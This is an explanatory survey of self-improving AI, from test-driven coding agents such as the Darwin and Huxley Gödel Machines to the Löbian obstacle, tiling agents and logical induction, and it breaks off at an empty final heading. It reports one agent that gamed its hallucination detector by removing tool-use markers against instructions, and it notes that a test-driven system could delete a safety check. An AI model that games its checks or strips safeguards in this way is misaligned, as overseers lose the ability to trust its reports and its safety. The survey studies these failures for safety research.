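The self-rewriting systems researchers later built use language models and test changes instead of proving them. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists Gödel Agent as the first such system based on Schmidhuber's idea. Gödel Agent changes its own code while running, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. For example, a new testing tool may help a coding agent in one setting and hinder it in another. Their system therefore tries each change and measures the result.

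It begins with one coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The model never changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. That agent uses the model to analyse logs of its own test performance, propose a new feature and add it to a copy of its code. The system tests the copy on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code, even if its score has dropped, because a change that lowers the score may lead to a better agent later. Two of the changes that led to the best agent on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, lowered the score.

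After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. The new features included more precise file editing and a step in which a model chose the best of several attempts at a task. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set, so part of the apparent gain was specific to the tasks used to select agents. Much of it still carried over, and the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its development.

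Zhang and colleagues also report that one agent gamed its test. The language model sometimes made up a tool call and its result instead of using the tool. To reduce this, they ran a separate search that rewarded agents for avoiding it. Their code inserted markers when the model really used a tool, and a detector treated any marker in the model's own text as a sign of faking. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by making real improvements, while another scored a perfect 2 by removing the markers, which left the detector nothing to find. The model still invented results. The second agent removed the markers despite instructions to leave them alone, and without access to the detector's code. Such gaming was more frequent when agents could see that code.

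### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that a coding agent's own test score was only weakly related to how well its best descendant did. Their system, which Schmidhuber co-developed, instead scores an agent's *clade*, meaning the agent and all its descendants. If an agent passes 4 of 10 tests and its two offspring pass 6 and 8 of 10, the clade's score is 18 out of 30, or 60%. The system uses these scores to choose which agent to modify next, with some randomness so that it also explores agents it has tested little.

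The table gives the main results for both systems. They used different language models, so the gains are more informative than the final scores.

| System | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin | Polyglot, full set | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Huxley | Polyglot | 20.3% | 30.5% |
| Huxley | SWE-bench, all 500 verified tasks | 53.2% | 61.4% |
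| Huxley | SWE-bench Lite, 207 unseen tasks | 34.8% | 40.1% |

In a direct comparison using the same models, the Darwin machine solved 53.3% of the 60 tasks, only two tasks fewer than the Huxley machine. The Huxley machine had a clearer advantage in computing time, using 517 processor-hours against the Darwin machine's 1,231. Wang and colleagues caution that high leaderboard scores may partly reflect overfitting to the benchmark. The result on unseen tasks, though smaller, is therefore better evidence of general improvement.

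Wang and colleagues also prove that anyone who knew the true long-term value of every clade could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. Their theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests can be repeated under the same conditions, that every modification uses the same amount of resources, and that proofs use none. These assumptions remove much of what made Schmidhuber's problem hard, including the work of searching for proofs. The theorem does not apply to the actual system, which has only estimates from a limited number of tests.

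*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) carries that theorem over to a self-improvement program for language models, but only by adding formal axioms and requiring a certified proof for each change. These requirements bring back the difficulties of the original machine.

### Later systems of 2026

Several systems change parts of the process that the Darwin machine kept fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents modify the procedure that proposes improvements, and extends the method beyond coding. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) develops coding agents by "comparative evolution", and the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves the evaluators along with the agents.

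Other work tries to reduce the amount of testing or make it more reliable. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) scores code edits before running them, and *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a method meant to work without evaluation. A system called AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if it passes a hidden evaluation, which makes it harder to tailor a change to the test. Scores have risen quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* cites a system by Liu and colleagues that reached 78.3% on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot, though a newer language model may account for much of the increase.

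Higher scores do not show that an agent has stayed safe. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) studies safety separately, tracking how agents' behaviour around authorisation changes as they are modified and examining why safety failures persist.

The incompleteness theorems do not limit which rewrites these systems can accept, because the systems do not require proofs. Limits on computation still apply. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that a single fixed program with the same language model, data and feedback could simulate the whole process of self-rewriting. A system therefore cannot solve a problem by rewriting its own code if no program with those resources can solve it.

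A system that relies on tests could easily make the improvement that the Gödel machine could not prove. It would delete the search for contradictions and keep the change because it then solved more test tasks in the same time. But test results don't guarantee that a change is good beyond the tests. The system could delete a safety check in the same way if the check slowed it down and none of the test tasks needed it.

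## 2013 to 2024: the Löbian obstacle and the attempts to remove it by logic

A system that tests its changes runs some risk with each one. If every rewrite independently had a 1% chance of corrupting the system's goal, the goal would have only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for a way to stop this risk from adding up. Their paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) studies agents that approve their successors by proof. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the paper, argues for this approach on the grounds that the ten-thousandth proof is as reliable as the first if the axioms are true, while average performance on test problems is a poor guide to a rare change that ruins how an agent represents its goal. The post also says that early self-modification will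 probably take place inside a computer chip, where events are predictable enough for proofs to apply.

### A parent and its successor

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, an agent acts only after proving, in a theory T, that the action either achieves its goal or leaves things undisturbed. In one example, the agent can write numbers into two registers. It earns $20 if the numbers add to 8 and multiply to 12, gets nothing if it leaves the registers alone, and loses $1,000 if it writes anything else. Writing 2 and 6 earns the $20, and T proves this in a few lines. Writing 3 and 5 costs $1,000 because their product is 15.

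Suppose the agent wants to build a successor to find the numbers instead. The successor has the same goal, uses the same theory T and also acts only on proofs. The parent can read the successor's code, but we assume it can't work out in advance which numbers the successor will write, since that would mean solving the problem itself. (That would be easy with two small numbers, but the example stands for problems where it isn't.) So the parent has to reason about every action the successor might take. For instance, it can check that the code writes to the registers only after accepting a valid proof.

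Let Safe(b) mean that action b achieves the goal or leaves things undisturbed. The parent needs this argument:

1. For every action b, if the successor takes b, then □Safe(b).
2. For every action b, □Safe(b) → Safe(b).
3. So for every action b, if the successor takes b, then Safe(b).

The parent can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code, and line 3 follows from the first two. The argument fails at line 2, which goes from "the successor proved it" to "it is true". By Löb's theorem, T proves □Safe(b) → Safe(b) only for actions that T proves safe. T proves that writing 3 and 5 is not safe, so if T also proved line 2, it would prove that writing 3 and 5 is safe and be inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

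Fallenstein and Soares found the same thing in their model of an agent with a default action. If the theory could prove that everything it proves is true, it would also prove that no available action is worse than the successor's default.

The agent's designers can accept all three lines. They trust the parent because they think T's theorems are true, and the same reasoning applies to the successor. The parent cannot repeat that reasoning in T, so it has to reject a copy of itself that its designers would accept.

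### Weaver's puzzle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff connected the obstacle with a puzzle about people that the mathematician Nik Weaver had raised in *Predicativity beyond Γ₀*. Weaver considers a rational person who has adopted some view of the foundations of mathematics. Suppose we can show that this person would accept every sentence in a certain set. The person should be able to see this too, and should then accept that the set is consistent. But the statement that the set is consistent is a further sentence, so the set did not contain everything the person would accept.

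Weaver was criticising logicians who claimed to know exactly where one school of mathematics must stop. In their account, we can see that a member of the school would accept each proof on a list, but the member cannot see this. One of several explanations Weaver considers is that the member sees that each sentence has an acceptable proof but cannot go on to accept all the sentences. Weaver finds it hard to imagine a plausible set of beliefs that would block this step. An agent that accepts only the theorems of T has such a set of beliefs.

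*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver's reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, applies the puzzle to a machine that may perform an action once it has proved a sentence A. The machine might find a short proof that A is provable (written □A) when the proof of A is astronomically long. An easy remedy is to let the machine act once it has proved either A or □A. But it might prove the disjunction "A or □A" without being able to prove either half, and then it would still not be permitted to act, even though a proof of either half would be enough.

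Ignoring the □ symbols altogether would be worse. Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1". Removing "PA proves" from both halves of that conditional leaves "if Con(PA), then 0 = 1", which is false.

### Successors with weaker theories

We say that one theory *trusts* another if it has the uniform reflection principle for it, which lets it treat the other theory's theorems as true. Line 2 of the parent's argument only requires the parent's theory to trust the successor's, and a theory can consistently trust a weaker one. So we can start with T₀ and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the uniform reflection principle for Tₙ, as in Feferman's progressions. A parent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆.

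Fallenstein and Soares point out that this agent can rewrite itself only seven times. The last version uses T₀ and cannot approve a successor in the same way.

A chain of successors that starts at an infinite stage must still end. A parent at stage ω trusts every Tₙ, but its successor must use a particular one. If that is stage 1,000,000, at most a million further successors can follow. A parent at a higher infinite stage has more stages to choose from, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. The same fact implies that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0.

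The successors also lose mathematical ability. If T₀ is PA, then T₁ proves that all Goodstein sequences reach 0, because PA proves that each case has a proof in PA, and T₁ assumes that whatever PA proves is true. A successor that uses PA cannot prove that all Goodstein sequences reach 0.

### Why an endless chain of trust collapses

An obvious repair is to number the theories in the other direction. Let T₀ be PA plus trust in T₁, let T₁ be PA plus trust in T₂, and so on forever. No theory includes trust in itself, and the chain has no last member. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits this definition, despite its apparent circularity.

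Unfortunately, all of these theories are inconsistent. Let D be the sentence "every Tₙ is inconsistent". We can argue as follows in PA:

1. Suppose PA proves D.
2. Then each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent, because Tₙ contains PA.
3. Each Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, because it trusts Tₙ₊₁.
4. So each Tₙ is inconsistent, which is what D states.

PA therefore proves "if PA proves D, then D". By Löb's theorem, PA proves D. Since PA's theorems are true, every Tₙ is inconsistent.

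Line 3 requires PA to prove, for all n at once, that Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁. The argument therefore does not rule out a chain in which each theory trusts the next but PA cannot prove this in general.

### Trust with a guard

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's first repair makes the trust conditional. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC", where ZFC is standard set theory. Tₙ is now PA plus, for each formula, the axiom "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ can be trusted on that formula".

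Suppose ZFC is consistent. Then every ψ(n) is true, and PA can prove each one by checking the number n. So each Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, and an endless line of agents can each approve the next. All the theories contain PA, so none is weaker than PA. But PA cannot prove the general statement that ψ(n) holds for all n, since that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. It also cannot prove that each Tₙ proves ψ(n), so line 3 of the collapse fails.

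The guard has to concern a theory other than PA. If ψ(n) stated that n does not code a contradiction in PA, the theories would be inconsistent again. The work on selector proofs showed that PA can prove that each of these sentences has a proof in PA, so line 3 would hold.

With ZFC in the guard, the theories are consistent if ZFC is. To show this, suppose T₀ proves 0 = 1. Then one of the axioms used must be false, and it must be a guarded axiom because the axioms of PA are true. A guarded axiom of T₀ can be false only if ψ(0) is true and T₁ proves something false. By the same argument, ψ(1) is true and T₂ proves something false, and so on. So ψ(n) is true for every n, which means that ZFC is consistent.

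This argument needs only PA with an added notion of truth for sentences of arithmetic. If T₀ proved 0 = 1, this extension of PA would prove that fact, and from it that ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves everything about numbers that the extension proves, so ZFC would prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too, and so are the later theories, because T₀ proves all of their theorems.

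A strange consequence of the repair is that every Tₙ proves that ZFC is inconsistent. The proof uses Löb's theorem again. Let E be "ZFC is inconsistent", and suppose PA proves that every Tₙ proves E. Then Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves E. If we work in Tₙ and assume that ZFC is consistent, then ψ(n) is true, so we can trust Tₙ₊₁, and E follows, which contradicts the assumption. Tₙ therefore proves E. We can carry out this reasoning in PA for all n at once, so by Löb's theorem, PA proves that every Tₙ proves E, and therefore every Tₙ does prove E.

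Since the theories are consistent, they still prove no false universal safety sentence. But they are not sound, and for some goals this is a serious problem. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is for someone to press a certain button eventually. The agent can press the button now or leave it for the next step. Suppose the agent at step n uses the guarded theory Tₙ. It can argue that if it waits, the next agent will either press the button or have a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that the button will get pressed anyway. Tₙ lets it trust such a proof, so it concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases and that it can wait. Every later agent can reason the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

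This is the *procrastination paradox*. An agent that uses ordinary set theory cannot trust its successor in this way, so it presses the button immediately. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must avoid the paradox. Almost the same paradox also affects an early system for probabilistic agents.

### An endless chain of sound theories

At a workshop in December 2013, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein found a version without the false belief. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* keeps the condition ψ(n) but weakens the statement that depends on it. Tₙ is PA plus the single axiom "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

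As before, PA proves each ψ(n), so each Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). When the safety condition is a universal sentence, a parent needs to trust only that its successor's theory is consistent. Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world", provided that a limited computation can determine whether the world still exists at any given time.

The consistency proof is simpler this time. Suppose, working in ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. Then ψ(n) is false and PA can prove this, so the extra axiom of Tₙ adds nothing to PA. So Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA + Con(PA), and Tₙ₋₂ adds another consistency statement. Going back to T₀ takes finitely many steps, and ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent.

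So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove that T₀ is inconsistent, and therefore that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent. So T₀ is consistent if ZFC is. If any later theory were inconsistent, the theory before it would prove that the later one is both consistent and inconsistent. All the theories are therefore consistent, so their extra axioms are true and the theories are sound.

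The earlier proof that ZFC is inconsistent no longer works, because it relied on trusting a proof of E. E states that some number codes a contradiction, so it is not a universal safety sentence. The claim that someone will eventually press the button is not a universal safety sentence either, so the agent cannot justify waiting by trusting a proof of it.

Each theory is still slightly weaker than the one before, since Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove its own consistency. But Fallenstein shows that the loss is limited. Logicians measure the strength of theories by ordinals. The ordinal of Tₙ never rises as n grows, and it can fall only finitely many times, so from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal.

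Fallenstein and Soares extended the method to agents that maximise reward over an endless future, with later rewards counting for less. If an action is worse than the default, then at some point its reward so far, plus the most it could still bring, will be less than the default's reward so far. A finite computation can detect this, so "this action is at least as good as the default" is also a universal safety sentence if all the quantities are computable.

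*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) states a theorem that limits this approach. No program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong, 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. 2-consistency is stronger than consistency and also rules out some false theorems of more complex forms. Sound theories are 2-consistent, and a theory that fully trusts another proves it 2-consistent. A program can list Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain, and each theory in it fully trusts the next, so at least one of them had to prove something false. Designers who want every theory to be sound must accept a more limited kind of trust.

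### An unknown number of steps

The second repair in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, which is due to Fallenstein, lets every agent use the same theory. We add to PA a symbol κ that stands for some natural number and do not specify which. For every sentence φ, we also add this axiom:

If κ > 0 and this theory proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

We also need the corresponding axioms for formulas with variables, so that a parent can reason about all of its successor's actions at once.

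The axioms hold whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they hold trivially. Suppose they hold when κ is n. Then so do all the theorems. Now let κ be n + 1, and let φ be a theorem. Replacing κ by κ − 1 in φ gives a sentence about n, which we know is true. So the axioms hold when κ is n + 1, and by induction they hold for every value. Every theorem that does not mention κ is therefore true, so this theory does not prove that ZFC is inconsistent.

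An agent that uses this theory must prove that its action leads to no violation *within κ steps*. Suppose it wants to hand over after one step to a successor with the same theory and rule.

- If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
- If κ is greater than 0, the parent first checks directly that no violation happens during the handover step. The successor will act only on a proof that its own action is safe for κ steps. By the axiom, the parent can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Together with the handover step, that makes κ steps.

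The parent can therefore approve the successor, which can approve its own successor in the same way. The theory never gets weaker.

From outside the theory, we can conclude that the parent's action is safe forever, because the theorem "no violation within κ steps" is true whichever number κ stands for. The parent cannot draw this conclusion inside the theory. When φ is 0 = 1, the axiom states that the theory is consistent if κ > 0. If the theory could replace κ by 1 in its own theorems, it would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. So the parent can prove safety only for κ steps, and it cannot prove that κ is greater than 0. It is also unclear what κ would mean to a real agent.

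The agent's uncertainty about κ prevents procrastination. To justify leaving the button to its successor, the agent would have to trust a proof, which it can do only if κ > 0. It cannot prove that κ > 0, so it presses the button. *Vingean Reflection*, a forum post about open problems in this area, says that this method and Fallenstein's sound chain both avoid the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. It adds that researchers were still dissatisfied with both but had not explained clearly enough what was missing.

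### What the repairs achieved

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff hoped for four things:

- *Succession without end*: every agent can approve a further successor.
- *A floor on strength*: no successor's theory falls below a fixed level.
- *Trust in an equal*: an agent can act on the news that another agent with the same theory has proved something.
- *Coherence*: if a theory proves that each case of a law has a proof in that theory, it also proves the law.

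Both repairs provide the first two, but neither fully provides trust in an equal. In the guarded chain, each theory trusts only the next one, and with κ, an agent can trust its own theory only on the condition that κ > 0.

Weaver's reply proves that no consistent, effectively axiomatised theory containing PA can have the coherence property. Such a theory proves that, for every n, it can prove that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction. Coherence would therefore let it prove its own consistency. An agent that uses κ can take this step only if κ > 0.

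### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver suggested that if a sentence A licenses an action, "A is assertible" should license it too, where *assertible* means that someone could justify A perfectly. Weaver's system can infer "A is assertible" from A, but it has no general rule for the reverse inference. It also doesn't assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. With these limits, the system can prove that all of its own theorems are assertible.

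This solves the puzzle about the machine that cannot act on "A or □A". A is assertible if it is either true or provable, so the machine can prove that A is assertible and may act. Weaver proves that if the underlying theory of arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. But the machine does not prove A itself, so its designers have to decide that assertibility is a good enough reason to act.

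Approving a successor that acts for itself is harder. Weaver first suggests avoiding the problem by letting the second agent prove theorems but not act. If the second agent must act, Weaver requires the first agent to prove that its goal is assertible κ₁ times over, meaning that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on. The second agent must prove that the goal is assertible κ₂ times over, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. The first agent knows that the second will act only on a theorem and that every theorem is assertible, which gives it the extra level it needs. All the agents can use the same system, and the chain can go on forever.

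No ordinary numbers can keep falling by one forever, so the κs must be non-standard. Weaver assumes without proof that versions of the main theorems still hold in this extended system. The reply calls Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions clever but non-standard in flavour, and suggests that this is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem. *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (Weaver, 2025) combines assertibility with a truth predicate that applies to sentences about truth, and proves the resulting system consistent.

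*A simple model of the loebstacle* also uses a single theory, PA, for all agents. Each agent can continue, quit or explode, and searches for proofs in a fixed order, starting with the highest payoff. Sensible agents should continue indefinitely, but they have no weaker theory to use instead of PA, so they would need to get the proofs about their successors from Löb's theorem. The post first examines a failure of self-trust.

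### Vingean reflection

In January 2015, MIRI published a report on *Vingean reflection*, its name for an agent's reliable reasoning about successors smarter than itself. The report argues that the usual model of a rational agent, which chooses the action with the highest expected utility, violates the Vingean principle that an agent cannot predict a smarter successor in detail. To compute the exact expected utility of building a successor, the agent would have to work out what the successor would do in every situation.

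Proof-based agents avoid this difficulty because a parent can prove a general fact, such as "every action will have passed the check", even if it knows much less than its successor about which actions will pass.

### Löb-safe logics

The obstacle also affects logics of belief and knowledge, which philosophers and game theorists use to describe rational agents. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) reads □φ as "the agent believes φ". The usual logics of belief satisfy all three of Löb's conditions. The third, formalised checking, becomes *positive introspection*, the condition that if the agent believes φ, it believes that it believes φ. If the agent can also consider sentences about its own beliefs, Löb's theorem follows.

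The most common logic of belief also assumes that a rational agent never believes a contradiction. The agent believes every theorem of the logic, so it believes this about itself. It therefore believes "if I believe a contradiction, the contradiction is true", because it believes the first part is false. By Löb's theorem, the agent then believes a contradiction.

Ahrenbach proposes two logics that avoid this by giving up positive introspection, so that an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. The first logic instead requires that if an agent believes φ, it does not believe that it fails to know φ. The second requires only that it does not *know* that it fails to know φ. Ahrenbach also considers keeping introspection and allowing knowledge to be false, but says this would go against the whole history of Western philosophy.

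Giving up positive introspection may be reasonable for people, who can be unsure what they believe, but it is much harder for an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of a theory. PA proves □φ → □□φ because it can describe how a program checks a proof. To avoid this, designers would have to use a much weaker theory or a different definition of "provable".

The two logics also fail for the agents they are meant to describe. Both keep the principle that whatever an agent knows is true, and the rule that it knows every theorem. Together these lead to a contradiction when applied to the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know it, so the sentence is true. But this reasoning proves the sentence, so by the rule the agent does know it. Logicians call this the knower paradox.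 Removing positive introspection does not help, because the argument does not use it. The argument does not apply to belief, since beliefs can be false.

### A test problem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not predict that the Löbian obstacle would stop anyone from building a self-improving AI. The announcement says their paper is very far from how a realistic AI would work, and that first-order logic represents most of the world outside a computer chip poorly. It compares the problem to chess. Knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is a long way from building a chess computer, but someone who cannot describe even that perfect player is confused about the game and has no hope of building a practical chess computer.

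In the discussion below the post, a defender of the paper concedes that the problem may be shallow and that people able to build a safe AI might solve it along the way. The defender's reason for working on it is that the problem is precise enough for people to tell whether a proposed solution works.

One critic in the same discussion thought this was not enough, because there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI and work on any one of them was unlikely to matter. The critic said we could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own scoring rules. The reply was that even a wrong model is useful, because researchers can then say exactly what it lacks. For example, the paper's methods do not carry over directly to probabilistic agents, because new evidence can lower a probability but cannot invalidate a proof.

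The self-rewriting systems of 2025 and 2026 keep changes that score well on tests, so they look more like the critic's chess program. Fallenstein and Soares made a narrower case for logic. They thought it was a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world but a natural one for reasoning about source code, and they expected self-improving systems to use it when they need to be very confident that a new version has some property.

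Researchers are still pursuing that use. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes requiring programs that can modify themselves to supply a proof with each modification, and argues that better verification tools and language models now make this worth trying. A fixed checker can examine these proofs without running into the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle returns if a modification replaces the checker with one that is just as strong and the old checker must approve in advance everything the new one will accept.

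## 2013 to 2026: agents that estimate instead of proving

An agent could judge its successor by estimating the probability that one of the successor's actions will be unsafe, instead of proving that all of them are safe. An engineer can likewise approve a bridge without proving that it will stand, if the chance of collapse is low enough. In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem, which causes the Löbian obstacle, does not carry over to agents that reason with probabilities.

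### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

Suppose a system assigns a probability to every sentence of arithmetic, including sentences about its own probabilities. Let □φ now mean "the system gives φ a probability of at least 99%". Löb's theorem would then state that the system proves □φ → φ only if it proves φ.

In Armstrong's counterexample, φ is 0 = 1. The system proves 0 ≠ 1, so it can prove that it gives 0 ≠ 1 a probability above 99%. If it can also prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 1%, which refutes □(0 = 1). A false statement implies anything, so the system proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, but it does not prove 0 = 1.

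This argument does not work for a theory T. A proof of 0 ≠ 1 in T does not rule out a proof of 0 = 1, because an inconsistent theory proves both. With probabilities, assigning more to a sentence leaves less for its negation.

Löb's proof fails at formalised checking, the condition □φ → □□φ. A system whose knowledge of its own probabilities is slightly inexact may give φ a probability of 99% but be certain only that it gives φ at least 98.9%. The proof uses a sentence L that means "if L has a probability of at least 99%, then φ". Because of this inexactness, we can derive only that if L has a probability of at least, say, 99.1%, then φ. This conditional statement is weaker than L, so we cannot conclude L, which the rest of the proof needs.

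### Nearly accurate self-knowledge

A month earlier, MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) had announced a proof by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász that a system with such beliefs can exist, which isn't obvious. The announcement calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a language like that of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences.

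No coherent system can know its own probabilities exactly. We can construct a sentence G that means "the system gives G a probability below 30%". If the system knew it gave G a probability below 30%, it would be certain G is true and would have to give it 100%. If it knew it gave G 30% or more, it would be certain G is false and would have to give it 0%.

Christiano and colleagues therefore ask for slightly less. Let P(φ) be the probability that the system gives φ. Their reflection condition is that, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

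If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If the system's probability for a sentence lies between two numbers, however close, the system assigns 100% to the statement that it does. The small error enters here, because the two numbers always differ and so never fix the exact value. The system can therefore give G a probability of exactly 30%. It assigns 100% to this probability being between 29.9% and 30.1%, and 30% to it being below 30%, which is what G states.

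For every n, the system is certain that its probability for G is within 1/n of 30%, but it also gives a 30% chance to that probability being strictly below 30%. No ordinary number is below 30% and within 1/n of it for every n, so if G is true, these beliefs can all be true only in a non-standard model. Agents that use this system are also vulnerable to a version of the procrastination paradox.

The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no program for computing them. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about the result, says that the Löbian obstacle is not yet resolved. Resolving it would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it. One commenter objected that nobody had shown that the probabilities were definable in the system's own language, and that without this the reflection condition "lacks teeth".

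A further limit resembles Gödel's second theorem. A system can satisfy the reflection condition and also be certain that its probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. But according to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, it cannot assign positive probability to the claim that they both are coherent and satisfy a reflection principle stated inside the system. A parent therefore could not use that claim as a reason to trust an exact copy of itself.

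### A market in mathematical claims

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published *logical induction*, a computable method for assigning probabilities to claims whose truth is fixed but would take too long to work out. For example, if nobody has calculated a very distant digit of π, it is reasonable to give a 10% chance that it is a 7.

The method treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. On each day:

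1. A program that lists the theorems of some theory, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), publishes a few more of them.
2. Traders, which are also programs, decide what to buy and sell at each possible set of prices.
3. The market chooses prices at which the traders together can make almost no profit.

The published theorems rule out some ways of assigning "true" and "false" to sentences, and we value a trader's shares under each way that remains. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no trader whose running time is at most polynomial in the number of days can exploit it.

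The older standard for rational beliefs required that no bookmaker be able to offer a set of bets that guarantees the bettor a loss. Demski and colleagues explain that this test assumes the bookmaker knows only what the bettor knows. A bookmaker who has worked out more consequences of the same axioms can easily win, so logical induction requires only that the beliefs be hard to exploit.

Suppose a program can quickly write down a sentence for each day, and every one of these sentences is a theorem of PA. If the market kept pricing them at 90 cents, a trader could buy one share a day and gain 10 cents on each when its proof appeared. The criterion therefore forces the prices towards $1, even if the proofs take far longer to find than the market has been running, because the trader only needs to notice the pattern.

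There is a small error here too, because a trader's orders must change continuously with the price, so it cannot buy at 29.99 cents and abruptly stop at 30. Continuity ensures that suitable prices exist even for sentences about the prices themselves. If each day has a sentence stating that its own price that day is below 30 cents, the prices of these sentences on their respective days approach 30 cents.

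### What the market believes about itself

Suppose the market uses PA, and let f be any function that a program can compute, however fast it grows. On day n, the market prices the sentence "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this price tends to $1. The market therefore comes to assign a probability near 1 that no such proof exists, even when f(n) is much larger than the length of any proof it could check.

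Con(PA), by contrast, covers proofs of every length. PA neither proves nor refutes it, so its price tends to a value strictly between $0 and $1. The market never becomes certain that PA is consistent, so there is no conflict with Gödel.

The *self-trust* theorem is closest to what a parent needs. Given that a sentence's price on some later day will be above 70 cents, the market's probability for that sentence today is at least about 70%. The theorem counts a price just over 70 cents as only partly "above", because a sharp cut-off would let in sentences like G.

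This replaces the step where the proof-based parent failed, which was inferring "it is true" from "the successor proved it". The market does not have to predict its later self's beliefs, and the later self can use the same method with more computing time.

All these results describe what happens in the limit. A market that makes an absurd mistake on each of the first million days can still satisfy the criterion, because a trader can gain only a limited amount from finitely many mistakes. No program can calculate, for every sentence, how long its price takes to settle. Suppose a program could calculate a day after which each sentence's price stays within 10 cents of its final value. The program could then wait until that day and output "yes" if the price was above 50 cents and "no" otherwise. It would output "yes" for every theorem of PA and "no" for every sentence that PA refutes. No program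 can do this, for the same reason that none can separate the programs that output 0 on their own number from those that output 1.

### An agent built on the market

Sam Eisenstat proved a limited tiling result for an agent that uses logical induction. Each day the agent outputs 0 or 1, and a known formula scores the whole infinite sequence of choices. Eisenstat assumes that the agent comes to value "whatever I choose" as highly as the particular action it then chooses, even if something else controlled a few of its earlier actions. Under this assumption, the agent in the limit expects no gain from handing any fixed number of its next choices to another efficient program.

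An analysis of the proof found several obstacles to a more general result:

- The agent must be able to work out the other program's choices in advance. The result therefore doesn't cover a successor as capable as the agent, which is the case the Vingean principle concerns.
- The agent gets no evidence about actions it never takes. If it is wrong about what a rewrite of its code would do, and so never tries it, it may stay wrong.
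- The number of steps must stay fixed. Each further step depends on another belief becoming accurate, and if the number keeps growing, some of these beliefs may always be too new to rely on.
- An environment that simulates the agent can penalise whatever it chooses and so give it a reason to change.

Occasional random actions would give the agent evidence about actions it would otherwise never try. But *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* notes that its tiling argument fails with such exploration, because the argument relies on the agent always taking the action it rates highest.

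### The tiling theorems of 2025

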